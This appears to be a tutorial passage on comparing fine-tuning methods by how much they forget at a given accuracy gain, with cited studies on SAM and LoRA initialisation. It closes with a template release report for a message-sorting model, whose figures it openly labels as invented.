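Suppose A and B come from one training method at a high and a low learning rate, and D and C come from another method at the same two rates. At the high rate, the first method forgets 12 points and the second forgets 4. At the low rate, the figures are 1 and 0. These comparisons make the first method look worse at preserving earlier abilities, but it also learns more at both rates. It is fairer to ask how little each method can forget while reaching a given accuracy:

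| Gain in accuracy required | Least forgetting, first method | Least forgetting, second method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 1 (B) | 0 (C) |
| 27 points | 1 (B) | 4 (D) |
| 30 points | 12 (A) | Not reached |

The second method is slightly better for a modest gain, and the first is better for a large one. With more settings, each column becomes a curve, and neither method is better overall if the curves cross.

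Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used such curves to compare starting models. They trained some with AdamW, a standard method, and others with SAM, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes to them. They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates, in about 3,500 runs. When models with 60 million parameters were tuned on code to the same loss on the new data, the loss on earlier data rose by about 0.1 for SAM and 0.5 for AdamW.

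Other training settings can serve as the axis too. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) varies which components of the weights LoRA starts from. The existing methods PiSSA and MiLoRA start from the largest and smallest components of each weight matrix, respectively. Across the full range, tested on image classifiers, accuracy levelled off at a similar maximum, but forgetting was lowest when LoRA started from components in the middle. Comparing only PiSSA and MiLoRA would have missed this best setting, which accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer.

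The competing methods should get a similar number of settings, and retesting each curve's best points on new items reduces the effect of luck.

### A one-page report for checkpoint B

The template below assumes that B's test results match its validation results. All figures and intervals are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Sorting customer messages, with software that rejects any invalid label. Not for drafting replies. |
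| Training | LoRA on 4,000 labelled messages. B is the first of five seeds, chosen in advance. |
| Scoring | Written labels, temperature zero, same instruction and items for both models |
| Selection | Best of four checkpoints on separate validation items. Only B was run on the test items. |
| Rule, fixed before training | Highest accuracy with no loss of consistency and at most 2 points of average forgetting. The whole 95% interval must meet each limit. |

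| Criterion and test size | Starting model → B | Change and 95% interval, in points | Mean and range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy, 1,000 messages | 62% → 90% | +28.0 (+24.8 to +31.2) | +27.0 (+25 to +29) |
| Consistency, 1,000 reworded messages | 88% → 92% | +4.0 (+1.7 to +6.3) | +3.4 (+2 to +5) |
| Directional test, 300 edited messages | 70% → 85% | +15.0 (+9.6 to +20.4) | Not measured |
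| Retention, five tests of 1,000 items | 71% → 70% | −1.0 (−1.8 to −0.2) | −1.4 (−2.1 to −0.9) |
| Largest loss: following instructions | 80% → 76% | −4.0 (−5.8 to −2.2) | Not measured |
| Threats passed to a human, 100 messages | 96% → 97% | +1.0 (−3.4 to +5.4) | Not measured |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release B for sorting messages. It meets both limits. |
| Other priorities | With equal weights on consistency and retention, A wins below 0.12 and C wins above 2. |
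| Internal evidence, not scored | Some components respond to exclamation marks. Adding or removing the marks in 500 messages changed 3% of labels. |
| Weak points | One of the five seeds forgot 2.1 points, so a retrained sorter needs its own tests. The threat test is too small to rule out a fall of three points. |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, and messages from new product lines |
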